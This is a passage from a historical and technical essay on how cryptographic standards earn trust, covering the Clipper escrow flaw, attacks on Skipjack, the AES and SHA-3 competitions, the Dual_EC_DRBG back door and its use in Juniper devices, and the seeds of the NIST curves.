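Matt Blaze found the first serious flaw, which was outside the cipher, without seeing any classified details. The NSA had given him sample cards containing a newer version of the chip and had agreed to let him publish his results. He did not know how Skipjack worked, what the family key was or how the chip computed the checksum. He could only send data to the card and see what it accepted.

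A receiving chip would not decrypt a message until it had a LEAF that passed its test. The chip did not have the sender's unique key, so it could not check whether the government could recover the session key from the LEAF. It could only test a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze showed that a user could find a LEAF that passed the test but was useless to investigators. The New York Times (1994) explained that the flaw let two people use Clipper for a conversation that the police could not decrypt, but did not let a third party read anyone's messages.

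NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied on 2 June 1994 that Blaze's technique left users' privacy intact. It also quoted his own estimate of a 28-minute delay, far too long to set up a phone call, though USACM noted that the technique would readily work for email. NIST added that government researchers had known a determined user could defeat the escrow feature and had accepted this. If so, the public learned of this deliberate compromise only from Blaze.

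A review of the cipher could not have caught this flaw. The panel was asking whether someone without the key could read a message, and the answer does not depend on the length of the checksum in the LEAF, which is a separate packet. A stronger cipher would have made the flaw worse for the government, because a user who bypassed the LEAF kept the full protection of Skipjack. NSA staff had briefed the panel on the LEAF's structure, so the reviewers might have noticed the problem in the wider review they postponed.

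Clipper faded for other reasons too. It needed special hardware, while software could encrypt messages at almost no cost, and AT&T was the only company to make a complete product with the chip.

### The cipher after 1998

The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, which let outsiders check the panel's verdict. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, thought the agency was covering for a mistake. The military's new messaging system could use only ciphers built into secure cards, the NSA could not install the cards fast enough, and a software version would have been hard to keep secret.

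A note dated the next day, *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, described an attack on 16 of the cipher's 32 rounds. In *Initial Observations on Skipjack*, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1999) then changed Skipjack only by removing three of its 320 XOR operations, and could break the altered cipher in a few seconds on a personal computer, using about 500 chosen messages. They concluded that Skipjack did not have "a conservative design with a large margin of safety".

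*Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes an attack, first presented in 1999, that came closer to the full cipher than any other. It uses differences between messages that can never occur. Skipjack treats a 64-bit message as four 16-bit words. If two messages enter round 5 differing only in the second word, their fourth words must be the same twelve rounds later. But if the two messages leave round 28 differing only in the first word, their fourth words must have been different at that same point. Both cannot be true, so no key can lead from the first pattern to the second.

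An attacker can use this to eliminate keys, because any key that would take a pair of messages through the impossible pattern must be wrong. Against 31 rounds, each suitable pair rules out about 2^32 keys. After 2^49 pairs, with much overlap, about an eighth of all the keys remain, which the attacker tries one by one. The whole attack takes about 2^78 steps, a quarter of the work of trying every key.

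With the last round restored, each pair rules out only about 2^16 keys, and analysing the pairs takes longer than an exhaustive search. The table compares several attacks by Biham's group on shortened versions of Skipjack with a search of the full cipher.

| Rounds | Chosen messages | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2^22 | 2^22 |
| 25 | 2^38 | 2^27 |
| 26 | 2^38 | 2^49 |
| 31 | 2^34 | 2^78 |
| 32 (full cipher) | a few known messages | 2^80 |

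None of these attacks broke the full cipher, so in that sense the panel's verdict held. Even the 31-round attack was no threat in practice, because nobody in 1999 could have carried out 2^78 steps. But it left a margin of only one round, and designers add spare rounds because attacks improve. Readers of the 1993 report had no reason to expect such a small margin, because the panel had written that the NSA removed even properties that merely hinted at weakness and that Skipjack was based on some of the agency's best technology.

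The panel can hardly be blamed for missing the 31-round attack, since nobody had published a general method of this kind in 1993. The NSA may have chosen the thin security margin deliberately, because a designer who knows exactly how strong each part is can leave out whatever is unnecessary. Schneier called Skipjack "very fragile" but thought its design sound. He could see why each element was there and found no strange constants, which counts against a trap door but does not rule one out.

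### Cleared outsiders as a check

The panel worked best where it could question the designer and then publicly describe exactly what it had done. Its report named the reviewers, disclosed how much they relied on the NSA, and gave conclusions definite enough for others to disprove later if they were wrong. This made the report much more valuable than a secret endorsement by the same five people would have been.

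The review's worst limits came from its terms. NIST chose the candidates, the clearance requirement narrowed the field, and the schedule ruled out a serious independent attempt to break the cipher. Biham's group had no access to the designer or the NSA's records, but they specialised in breaking ciphers and had the full specification. Within months they had learned more about Skipjack's security margin than the panel had told the public.

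The panel could also have given a more useful answer without publishing the cipher. It had already disclosed that Skipjack had 32 rounds. If it had added how many of them the best known attack could break, readers could have judged the security margin, though the NSA might have objected that the figure revealed what its codebreakers could do. The outside assessors proposed for the classified American benchmark for frontier AI would also have to choose between giving only a verdict and reporting a margin. The public could check the Skipjack verdict only because the NSA released the cipher five years later, which nobody had promised in 1993.

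## The Advanced Encryption Standard and open competition

By 1997 the key of NIST's DES cipher was too short, and hardly anyone outside the government wanted its other cipher, Skipjack. Applying DES three times would have been secure but slow, so NIST decided to hold an open competition for a replacement. In *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021), Miles Smid, who led the project, writes that NIST had learned from the Clipper affair that a cipher the government designed and evaluated alone would struggle to win acceptance.

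### The rules of the contest

On 2 January 1997 NIST announced that it wanted an "unclassified, publicly disclosed" cipher, and published draft criteria for comment. The draft did not set a key length and required only that users be able to increase it as needed. NIST wanted to avoid another dispute like the one over DES's 56-bit key, so it hoped to find a length that nobody would call too short or wastefully long.

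Seventy-three people discussed the draft at a workshop on 15 April, where participants said that keys of 128 and 256 bits should be mandatory. The formal call for candidates, on 12 September, required keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. This time NIST could show that the key length had come from an open meeting. The call also required the cipher to encrypt 128 bits at a time, because DES's 64-bit blocks were becoming vulnerable to certain attacks.

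Each submission had to include:

- a complete specification, with source code
- a design rationale, including where any constants and tables came from
- the designers' own analysis of known attacks
- a list of any patents the cipher might infringe, with written agreements to make it royalty-free if it won.

Some people at the workshop wanted to submit proprietary high-speed software. NIST refused because evaluators needed to see the code. NIST later warned that it might use antitrust law against anyone who hid a patent and then tried to enforce it.

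Few academic cryptographers had travelled to the workshop on NIST's campus, so NIST held its later conferences immediately before or after events they already attended.

### From fifteen candidates to five

NIST received 21 packages by the deadline of 15 June 1998 and rejected six as incomplete. It presented the other 15 to an audience of 200 in Ventura, California, that August. Their designers came from twelve countries and included IBM, Deutsche Telekom and a small Costa Rican company. The designers took questions, and audience members began suggesting attacks on the spot.

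By the following spring, analysts had reported serious weaknesses in five candidates, according to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999). Cryptographers count any method faster than trying every key as an attack, even if nobody could carry it out. An attack on MAGENTA, the Deutsche Telekom cipher, took 2^97 steps, less than a billionth of the work of trying every 128-bit key. In another cipher, HPC, one in 256 of the 128-bit keys had about 2^30 equivalent keys that encrypted everything identically. NIST confirmed both findings, along with an attack on the Australian cipher LOKI97. All five candidates were also among the slowest, which made them easy to eliminate.

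In March 1999, 180 people met in Rome to discuss the candidates, and many filled in a feedback sheet saying which should go forward. Rijndael, from Belgium, got 77 votes for and 1 against. RC6, Twofish, MARS and Serpent followed, well ahead of the sixth candidate, which got 27 for and 13 against. LOKI97 got 1 for and 86 against. NIST treated the votes as unofficial, but the five finalists it named in August were the top five. NIST may have followed the vote, or it may have reached the same view by reading the same papers.

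Designers could make small changes between the two rounds. IBM altered MARS to use less memory, and analysts then had the whole second round to study the new version.

The second round ran until 15 May 2000 and brought 136 sets of comments. About 230 people attended its conference in New York in April. Nobody had broken the full version of any finalist, so attention turned to shortened versions. The table gives the counts from *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000) and the results of the New York straw poll. The poll figures are second-hand, taken from Wikipedia by way of a mailing-list post, *AES cryptosystem contenders... a look back*.

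| Finalist | Rounds | Most rounds attacked | NIST's view of the margin | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | 10, 12 or 14 | 7, 7 or 9 | adequate | 86–10 |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | high | 59–7 |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | high | 31–21 |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | adequate | 23–37 |
| MARS | 32 | 21 | high | 13–84 |

### Serpent's margin against Rijndael's speed

The main technical dispute was about how many spare rounds a cipher needs. Serpent's designers, including Eli Biham, who co-discovered the differential attack on DES, used twice as many rounds as they believed necessary against known attacks. Rijndael, by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, used 10 rounds for a 128-bit key, 12 for 192 bits and 14 for 256. With a 128-bit key, the best published attacks reached 6 of Serpent's 32 rounds and 7 of Rijndael's 10.

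Rijndael looks much weaker by this count, which treats practical and impractical attacks alike. A determined attacker could break six rounds of Rijndael with about 2^44 steps and about 26 billion chosen messages. The attack on seven rounds took 2^120 steps and required the encryption of 99.8 per cent of all possible 128-bit blocks, which would leave the attacker almost nothing to decrypt.

Nechvatal and colleagues gave other reasons for not relying on the ratio. A simple cipher is easy to study, so it may attract more attacks in a limited time and score badly. A cipher built from unfamiliar parts may score well because nobody has yet learned how to attack them. They used the raw counts as a first approximation and called Serpent's margin "high" and Rijndael's "adequate", but did not define the boundary between the two grades.

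Serpent's spare rounds slowed it down, but how much depended on the machine. In NIST's test on a Pentium III, Rijndael with a 128-bit key took 805 clock cycles and Serpent took 1,261. On an 8-bit processor of the kind found in smart cards, another group measured 9,464 cycles for Rijndael and 126,074 for Serpent. On an Apple PowerPC, the two were nearly equal in speed. Serpent did very well in dedicated hardware, and it was the fastest finalist when a chip could work on many blocks at once.

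Adding rounds to Rijndael was an obvious compromise. In New York, a panel of designers from the five teams said which cipher they would choose other than their own. Rijmen chose RC6, and the other four chose Rijndael, provided it had at least 18 rounds. But the extra rounds would have removed much of its speed advantage. In NIST's test, each additional round took about 88 cycles, so 18 rounds would have taken about 1,500, more than Serpent. In another group's test on similar processors, the same calculation gives about 640 cycles, compared with 953 for Serpent.

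NIST did not change the number of rounds. Commenters disagreed about how many to add and to which ciphers, and it was not always clear how a version with more rounds would generate its keys. Analysts would also have had to repeat or estimate the performance measurements. Rijmen and Daemen saw no need to add rounds.

### NIST's written reasons

NIST announced on 2 October 2000 that it had chosen Rijndael. Nechvatal and colleagues wrote that all five finalists offered adequate security and that any of them "could serve admirably". Rijndael won because it was consistently fast in both software and hardware, set up new keys quickly and needed very little memory. Nechvatal and colleagues also judged its operations among the easiest to defend against attackers who measure a chip's timing or power use.

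NIST considered giving each cipher a numerical score but decided against it. The public comments showed little agreement on how to weight the criteria, and NIST thought that inventing weights without a thorough public discussion would look unfair. An outsider can therefore check most of the facts behind the choice against published measurements, but cannot recalculate the result. Someone who cared more about extra encryption rounds as a safety margin than about performance on smart cards could reasonably have chosen Serpent from the same data.

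The designers also had to address the suspicion of trap doors that had followed DES. Serpent's designers generated their S-boxes from those of DES by a fixed procedure. RC6 had no S-boxes, and its only constants were well-known mathematical ones. Rijndael's S-box was defined by a short formula, a kind of division followed by a simple rearrangement of bits, which left little room for a secret choice. Its designers said that anyone who distrusted the S-box could replace it. Some commenters worried that so much mathematical structure might help an attacker, but their concern was whether the design was sound, not whether it hid a trap door, and nobody had turned it into an attack.

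After a 90-day comment period on the draft standard, NIST published Rijndael as FIPS 197, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), on 26 November 2001.

### The NSA's part in the competition

NIST asked the NSA at the start whether it objected to an open competition. The NSA did not object, and it also decided not to enter a cipher. Smid recalls that NIST had dreaded an NSA entry, because a win would have made the contest look rigged and a loss might have angered and embarrassed the NSA's staff.

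The NSA's documented contribution was to measure how fast the finalists would run as chips. In *Hardware Performance Simulations of Round 2 Advanced Encryption Standard Algorithms*, Weeks, Bean and colleagues simulated each cipher in two layouts, one small and one fast, and checked the outputs against the designers' test values. NIST made their report public in May 2000. Its archive also holds the NSA's hardware code, but the code dates from August, after public comments had closed, so outsiders probably could not rerun the simulations in time to influence the choice. Outsiders could still compare the NSA's results with hardware studies by other groups.

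If the NSA had reported a classified weakness in a candidate, NIST would have had to drop the cipher without telling the public why. Smid writes that the two agencies discussed this problem and found no good answer, and that NIST went ahead in the hope that it would not arise. The NSA reported no such weakness, but no open competition can rule out the possibility that it knew of one and kept quiet. In 2003 the US government approved AES for Secret information with any of its key lengths, and for Top Secret information with 192- or 256-bit keys.

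### The SHA-3 competition and Keccak's capacity

NIST used the same method to choose a new hash function. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of bits, called the hash. Digital signature schemes usually sign the hash instead of the whole message. An attacker may look for a collision, which is two different messages with the same hash. For a good hash of n bits, this takes about 2^(n/2) attempts. Finding a preimage, a message that matches a given hash, should take about 2^n.

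The competition opened on 2 November 2007 and attracted 64 submissions from 200 cryptographers, according to Bernstein's *Cryptographic competitions*. On 2 October 2012 NIST chose Keccak, whose team included Joan Daemen, one of the two designers of Rijndael.

Keccak works on a state of 1,600 bits. It XORs each piece of the message into one part of the state, scrambling all 1,600 bits after each piece. It then reads the hash from the same part. The number of bits in this part is called the rate. The rest of the state is called the capacity, and Keccak never XORs the message into it or reads the hash from it.

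The capacity limits how secure Keccak can be. If two messages leave the same bits in the capacity, an attacker can choose the next piece of each message to cancel any difference in the rest of the state, which makes the two states identical and gives a collision. With c bits of capacity, finding such a match should take about 2^(c/2) attempts, however long the hash is. A larger capacity is safer but slower, because it leaves less room for the message in each step.

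Keccak's designers had submitted versions with a capacity of twice the length of the hash. In 2013 NIST proposed to reduce it.

| Function | Capacity as submitted | Capacity NIST proposed | Work to find a preimage, as submitted | Work under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA3-224 | 448 | 256 | 2^224 | 2^128 |
| SHA3-256 | 512 | 256 | 2^256 | 2^128 |
| SHA3-384 | 768 | 512 | 2^384 | 2^256 |
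| SHA3-512 | 1,024 | 512 | 2^512 | 2^256 |

The work needed to find a collision would have stayed the same (2^128 for SHA3-256, for example). In return, each step of SHA3-256 would have processed 24 per cent more of the message, and each step of SHA3-512 almost 90 per cent more.

The argument for the change was that a system is only as strong as its weakest part, so if an attacker can find a collision in 2^128 steps, it makes little sense to require that finding a preimage take 2^256. The Keccak Team (2013) said the plan had come out of its discussions with NIST that February, and that John Kelsey of NIST had presented it publicly later that month. The team called 128 bits of security "rock-solid".

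Kelsey, who had helped design Twofish before joining NIST, described the plan again at a conference in August. Windows on Theory's *crypto day 4* (2013) called it a "bombshell", because the change seemed within limits the designers had endorsed but was not part of the official entry. The revelations about the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption came weeks later, and people who had ignored the proposal became suspicious of it.

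Some critics accepted that NIST was acting in good faith. Zooko (2013), in *my comment to NIST about reducing capacity in SHA-3*, said he did not believe there was a secret agenda, but argued that many uses of a hash function do not need the extra speed. Nicholas Weaver, commenting on Schneier's *Will Keccak = SHA-3?* (2013), objected to the procedure. He wrote that people trusted AES partly because NIST had adopted the winner unmodified, and that changing Keccak now would "betray the process".

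Kelsey replied on 30 September, in a message titled *Sha3* (2013), that NIST had been posting slides about its plans for six months. He mocked the idea that someone had devised the new version in a basement at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters. The same day, Keccak's designers, Bertoni, Daemen and colleagues (2013), wrote that NIST's plan was technically fine but suggested a capacity of 512 bits for all four functions "to improve public acceptance".

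NIST went further and restored the original capacities. Heimes (2013), in *SHA-3 (Keccak) support may need to be removed before 3.4*, relayed the news from NIST's mailing list on 1 November. NIST kept the lower capacities in two additional functions, SHAKE128 and SHAKE256, which let users choose the output length. It published the standard in August 2015.

NIST had a good mathematical case for the change, since nobody is likely to carry out 2^128 steps, and the designers had agreed to it. But an engineer who replaced the older SHA-512 with SHA3-512 would have expected the same resistance to preimages and got less. The other finalists' designers had also had no chance to trade security for speed in this way.

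A competition tests the designs that people submit, so if the standards body later changes the winner, the change needs its own review, with the new parameters, the reasons for them and time for objections. NIST followed a similar principle in 2000 when it declined to add rounds to Rijndael, even though more rounds would probably have made the cipher stronger. It announced its change to SHA-3 openly in conference talks, but that is not the same as asking the public to review it. NIST would still have had to take comments on a draft standard, so the ordinary procedure might have brought out the same objections later.

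### The price of an open competition

Competitions are slow. AES took almost five years from the first announcement to the published standard, and SHA-3 took nearly eight. Federal agencies and banks were still using DES when the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine to crack it in 1998, more than three years before AES was published.

Open competitions also depend on unpaid volunteers. Smid writes that NIST had no money for outside research and feared it had too few staff to analyse every candidate. It could offer the winner prestige and everyone else a subject for research papers. Enough cryptographers took part, but they chose which ciphers to study, and in the first round NIST received no security analysis of some candidates. Both attacks on shortened versions of Twofish that NIST listed in its final report came from Twofish's own designers. A cipher may therefore have no published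 attacks because it is strong or because nobody was interested enough to study it.

Ronald Rivest, one of RC6's designers, suggested that NIST encourage more analysis after choosing the winner. In 2021, AES became the first standard to go through a new NIST review process, with Mouha and Dworkin's *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*.

Organising a competition also takes work. Bernstein (2021), who ran a later one called CAESAR, recalled sending more than 500 administrative messages. He considered the public analysis of submissions to be the competition's real content, and said that this "takes time".

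The benefits are harder to measure. A NIST-sponsored study in 2018 estimated that AES had produced benefits worth 29 times its cost for the 74 organisations that supplied usable figures, and almost 2,000 times when the researchers extrapolated to whole industries. The larger figure therefore depends heavily on the extrapolation. Both figures also measure the value of having a good cipher, which NIST might have got without a competition. A better argument for the competition is that the losing designs and the attacks on them taught cryptographers a great deal about how to build ciphers.

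A competition also needs criteria that the organisers can state in advance. NIST could specify key and block sizes, and everyone agreed that a method faster than trying every key counted as an attack. But NIST could not say in advance how much speed a cipher should give up for extra rounds as a safety margin, so it had to use its judgement and explain the decision afterwards.

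## Dual_EC_DRBG and constants without a published origin

Designers who entered the AES competition had to say where their constants came from. In June 2006, less than five years after publishing AES, NIST issued a guideline on random-number generators that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator supplied by the NSA that used a constant the agency had produced in secret. Whoever produces such a constant can keep a number that lets them predict the generator's output, and nobody outside the NSA could tell whether the agency had kept one.

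### Why encryption depends on random numbers

A cipher protects a message only while nobody can guess the key, so keys have to be random. A computer gathers a little true randomness from unpredictable physical events, and a pseudorandom generator expands it into as many bits as programs need. The generator keeps a secret number called its state, which it updates by a fixed rule as it produces output. Anyone who learns the state can therefore compute the output that follows.

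Eavesdroppers see some of that output. When a browser opens a secure connection, the server sends it a random value unencrypted, then uses the same generator to make the secret numbers behind the encryption key. An eavesdropper who could work out the generator's state from the public value could also compute the key. If the connection used AES, the eavesdropper could then decrypt the traffic without breaking AES. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that this also works on traffic recorded earlier.

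### The two points and the number that links them

Dual_EC_DRBG does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, here a finite set of points (x, y) that satisfy a fixed equation. Adding two points by a certain rule gives a third point on the curve, and adding s copies of a point P gives sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even if s has 256 bits, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP.

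The designers fixed two points, P and Q. Let s₁ be the current state, and let x(...) mean the x-coordinate of a point. In the smallest version, one step goes like this:

- **Output:** r₁ = x(s₁Q). The generator drops the first 16 of the 256 bits and releases the other 240.
- **Next state:** s₂ = x(s₁P).

P is the curve's standard starting point. Q is an additional constant, and the NIST document did not explain how anyone had derived it. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, pointed out that because the number of points on the curve is prime, there must be some number d for which P = dQ. Finding d from P and Q alone would mean breaking elliptic-curve cryptography in general. But someone who already knows d can attack the generator in four steps:

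1. Try all 2^16 (65,536) values of the missing 16 bits. Each gives a candidate for r₁, though about half of them match no point on the curve.
2. Use the curve's equation to find the y-coordinate. For the right candidate, this gives the whole point R = s₁Q. The equation allows two values of y, but both lead to the same answer.
3. Multiply by d: dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P.
4. Take the x-coordinate of s₁P, which is s₂, the next state.

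The attacker runs the generator forward from each candidate and keeps the one that matches the next few bytes of output. An ordinary computer can do this easily. Whoever makes Q can also get d easily, by picking d first and then calculating a matching Q.

A second, more visible defect was that the generator's output was slightly biased. For any 240-bit output, about half of the 65,536 ways to fill in the missing bits match points on the curve, but the exact number typically varies by about 0.4 per cent between outputs, so some outputs are slightly more likely than others. Dropping many more bits would have reduced the bias and also closed the back door, since an attacker who had to guess 128 missing bits would have 2^128 candidates to try.

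### What the committees knew before publication

The generator reached NIST through X9, a committee that writes standards for the American financial industry. NIST developed its own guideline, Special Publication 800-90, alongside the X9 standard, and the two had much the same text. NIST posted an X9 draft for a workshop in July 2004 but took it down afterwards, and X9 charged for its published standards, so few outsiders studied the design. Neither the workshop papers nor the guideline identified the NSA as the source of the generator.

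On 27 October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at the workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key. Anyone with that private key could calculate d. Johnson added that Q could have been generated differently, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

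Others did understand the back door. By January 2005, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company, had applied for a patent that covered both using it and avoiding it. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the attack to X9 later that year. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices already using them to remain eligible for certification. It said other users could reasonably generate their own points.

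Brown later said he had tried to make the problem public quietly, through the patent. The patent office referred the application to the Department of Defense, which did not ask for secrecy, and the World Intellectual Property Organization published it in July 2006, after NIST had issued its guideline. This made the full method public, but as Bernstein and colleagues note, hardly anybody noticed it until the end of 2013.

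Two papers on the bias also appeared before the guideline did. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST his paper in March 2006, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved his attack in a second paper in May. Gjøsteen had missed NIST's February deadline for comments, but NIST acted on other late comments. In 2014, NIST acknowledged to its outside advisers that these concerns should have led to larger changes. Edward Felten of Princeton University, one of the advisers, reported that NIST kept the generator at the NSA's urging and that the NSA had said the bias did not need fixing.

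The international standard went through a similar process. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a draft on random-number generators that did not include Dual_EC_DRBG, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved it. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It supplied a 153-page replacement based on the X9 draft, with the same P and Q, and ISO adopted a standard that included the generator in 2005.

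### The option to generate other points

NIST responded to the concern about Q by adding an appendix on how users could generate their own points. NIST advised against doing so, saying that users might pick weak ones.

Dual_EC_DRBG was optional, one of four generators in the guideline. But a vendor who chose it and wanted a FIPS 140-2 certificate, which federal buyers look for, had to use the published points. That restriction was in the 2004 draft and remained when NIST added the appendix. The testing laboratories checked a product's output using only the NSA's points, so a vendor who took the precaution in the appendix could not get the generator certified.

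The appendix also required users who generated their own points to do so in a verifiably random way. Felten pointed out that NIST did not ask the NSA to show that the points everyone else would use had been generated that way.

Certification did not even reliably show that a product worked. A certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library, failed its self-test whenever it was set to use Dual_EC_DRBG, so probably nobody ever used that option.

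### From the 2007 talk to withdrawal

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, both of Microsoft, presented the attack in a short talk at a cryptography conference in California. Bruce Schneier then warned readers of *Wired* not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers, and that it would not withdraw the generator.

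Over 50 certified products included Dual_EC_DRBG, and the security company RSA had made it the default in BSAFE, a library that other companies built into their software. Most cryptographers had thought nobody used it, because it was thousands of times slower than its rivals and there seemed to be no reason to choose it.

On 5 September 2013 The New York Times, ProPublica and The Guardian reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence its standards. The Times wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days NIST recommended against using the generator and reopened the guideline for comment. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) records that on 19 September RSA told developers to stop using the generator, which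 was RSA's own default. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made it the default. By June 2014 NIST had withdrawn the generator.

Nobody outside the NSA has published the secret number d, so the researchers who tested the attack had to supply their own. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven others replaced P and Q in several encryption libraries with points for which they knew d. They then used a cluster of 16 processors to try to break secure web connections.

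| Library | Bits to guess | Longest time to recover the state |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE, C version | 16 | about 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE, Java version | 32 | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, several connections observed | 32 | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection observed | about 34 | 3 hours |

The attack times differ mainly because some libraries reveal fewer bytes of continuous output. A repaired copy of OpenSSL was harder to attack because it mixed in extra data, such as the time in microseconds, before each request. In the 2006 version of the generator, such data could defeat the back door entirely when the attacker saw no more than 30 bytes of output. In March 2007 NIST added another state update at the end of each request. This made the back door work again, though the attacker still had to guess the extra data.

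The change was officially meant to protect past output if somebody stole the generator's state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler change would have protected it better without helping an attacker. Anyone who follows the algebra can check this and see that NIST's change was a poor one, but the algebra cannot show why NIST made it.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt something so ugly and slow. He also said nobody had met his challenge to generate their own parameters and show that the attack worked in practice, but researchers had posted such results the month before. His account is also hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA, which would have spread the generator to RSA's customers.

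The case against Dual_EC_DRBG is strong. The weakness can be shown mathematically, the NSA supplied the points, and according to Johnson's email, the agency blocked the obvious way of avoiding suspicion. The leaked documents show a motive. Final proof would require d, which only its owner could publish.

### The findings of NIST's outside advisers

In April 2014, NIST's director asked the agency's standing advisory body, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to have outside experts review how NIST made cryptographic standards. The committee appointed seven, including Ronald Rivest, whose cipher RC6 had been an AES finalist. Federal rules on advisory committees prevented the experts from writing a joint report, so each wrote their own, which let readers see where they disagreed.

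Felten concluded that the generator very likely contained a trapdoor created by the NSA. Steven Lipner of Microsoft found no clear sign that either the NSA or NIST had deliberately weakened it, though he called the NSA's secrecy about the constants unjustified. Both men agreed that NIST had handled the matter badly.

NIST had no elliptic curve experts on its staff at the time. Its employees concentrated on the generators they understood and deferred to the NSA on Dual_EC_DRBG. In an internal draft, Kelsey had written that he was "really blowing smoke here" about the generator's security and asked for help from someone who knew the subject. NIST staff told the advisers that they had asked whether they thought the generator had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise something that could have one.

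I find no better short statement of what went wrong than that admission, which also fits NIST's 2007 letter to Schneier.

NIST should have asked whether Dual_EC_DRBG could contain a trapdoor. By 2005, the mathematics had shown that it could. NIST instead asked a question that it could answer only by guessing at the NSA's intentions.

The review took only about five weeks from the first meeting to the first reports, and nobody from the NSA attended. The NSA was still vetting its correspondence with NIST for release, and Felten noted that he had not seen some relevant documents. Lipner also found that NIST had answered objections informally, so it later struggled to show what it had decided and why.

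The advisory committee urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, use open competitions where it could, and put itself in a position to reject the NSA's advice. Felten added that a standard should resist trapdoors by design. In this case, NIST could have passed the output through a one-way function, which would have stopped an attacker from recovering the generator's internal state, no matter who had chosen Q. It could also have generated new points in a public ceremony.

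NIST published its new rules on 31 March 2016 as Internal Report 7977, after two public drafts. Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* (2016) described them as part of an effort to rebuild trust. The rules require an explanation of where constants come from, and an answer like the NSA's "secure, classified way" would not satisfy that requirement. But the rules are NIST's own policy, which it promised to review every five years, and the law still requires it to consult the NSA. Critics later accused NIST of breaking its promises of openness in its work on post-quantum encryption.

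### Juniper's own Q and the intruder's replacement

Juniper Networks had already used its own Q, as the appendix allowed, in its NetScreen devices, which encrypt traffic between offices over a virtual private network (VPN). In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in the devices' operating system that could let an attacker decrypt this traffic. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) describes how outside researchers compared versions of the software and found that the intruder had changed only a few constants in the random-number generator, of which Q was the important one.

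Juniper had claimed in 2013 that its devices were safe because they passed the output of Dual_EC_DRBG through a second generator. The second generator would have blocked the attack, much as Felten's one-way function would have, but it never ran. A counter controlled when the program stopped producing output, and an earlier step had already set that counter to its final value, so the device released the raw output of Dual_EC_DRBG.

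The same 2008 release that introduced Dual_EC_DRBG made the attack easier in other ways. It increased the length of the random values the device sent at the start of a connection from 20 bytes to 32, and a practical attack needs at least 26. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no security benefit from values longer than 20 bytes. The release also generated these values in advance, usually before the secret keys, so an attacker could work forward from the values to the keys. These changes look suspicious, but they could also have come from a careless rewrite, and it is impossible to tell which from the code alone.

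The researchers put their own Q into a real device and decrypted a VPN connection without seeing any other traffic. They also had to change the stored answers that the device used to test itself, because those answers were based on Juniper's Q.

Choosing a different Q therefore protects users from the NSA only if the NSA does not know the new secret number, and Juniper's customers could not check who knew it. It also leaves the mechanism in place for anyone who can later alter the software. The intruder did not need to steal anyone's key, because replacing the constant was enough. This weakens the argument that a back door is acceptable when only one's own government holds the key.

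### The seeds of the NIST curves

The NSA also chose the fifteen elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures and agreeing on keys. These matter far more than Dual_EC_DRBG because so many products use them. The procedure for generating the curves that NIST calls pseudorandom starts with a string of bits called a seed. The hash function SHA-1 turns the seed into numbers that define a curve. If the curve fails the known tests for weakness, the procedure discards it and tries another seed.

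Anyone can repeat the calculation, and NIST has confirmed that the published seeds produce the published curves. The hash also prevents anyone from starting with a particular curve and working back to a seed. But the NSA supplied the seeds, and NIST could not tell its advisers how many seeds the agency had tried.

Suppose the NSA knew of a weakness that affected one curve in a million and that nobody else had discovered. It could try seeds until one produced a weak curve, which would take about a million attempts on average, and then hand over only that seed. The published record would look the same as if the NSA had used its first seed. If the weakness affected only one curve in 2^100, the search would be hopeless, so the theory requires a weakness that is both secret and fairly common.

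Cryptographers know of no such weakness in the curves, and nobody has described a mechanism for one. This is the main difference from Dual_EC_DRBG, where the number d certainly exists and researchers have shown what someone who knows it could do. No leaked document discussed in the advisers' reports singles out the curves, and Felten concluded only that he could not rule out a trapdoor. A secret weakness would also have been risky to plant, because any mathematician who discovered it could use it against American systems too. With Dual_EC_DRBG, by contrast, an outsider cannot find d from the published points without breaking elliptic-curve cryptography itself.

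The missing records are still a defect. Decades of study support the soundness of the curves, but without the records we cannot tell whether the curves were chosen honestly, and further testing by NIST cannot settle that. Newer designs are also better in some respects, such as resistance to attackers who measure a device's timing or power use, which is a reason to add curves whatever one thinks of the NSA.

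### Constants from a public rule

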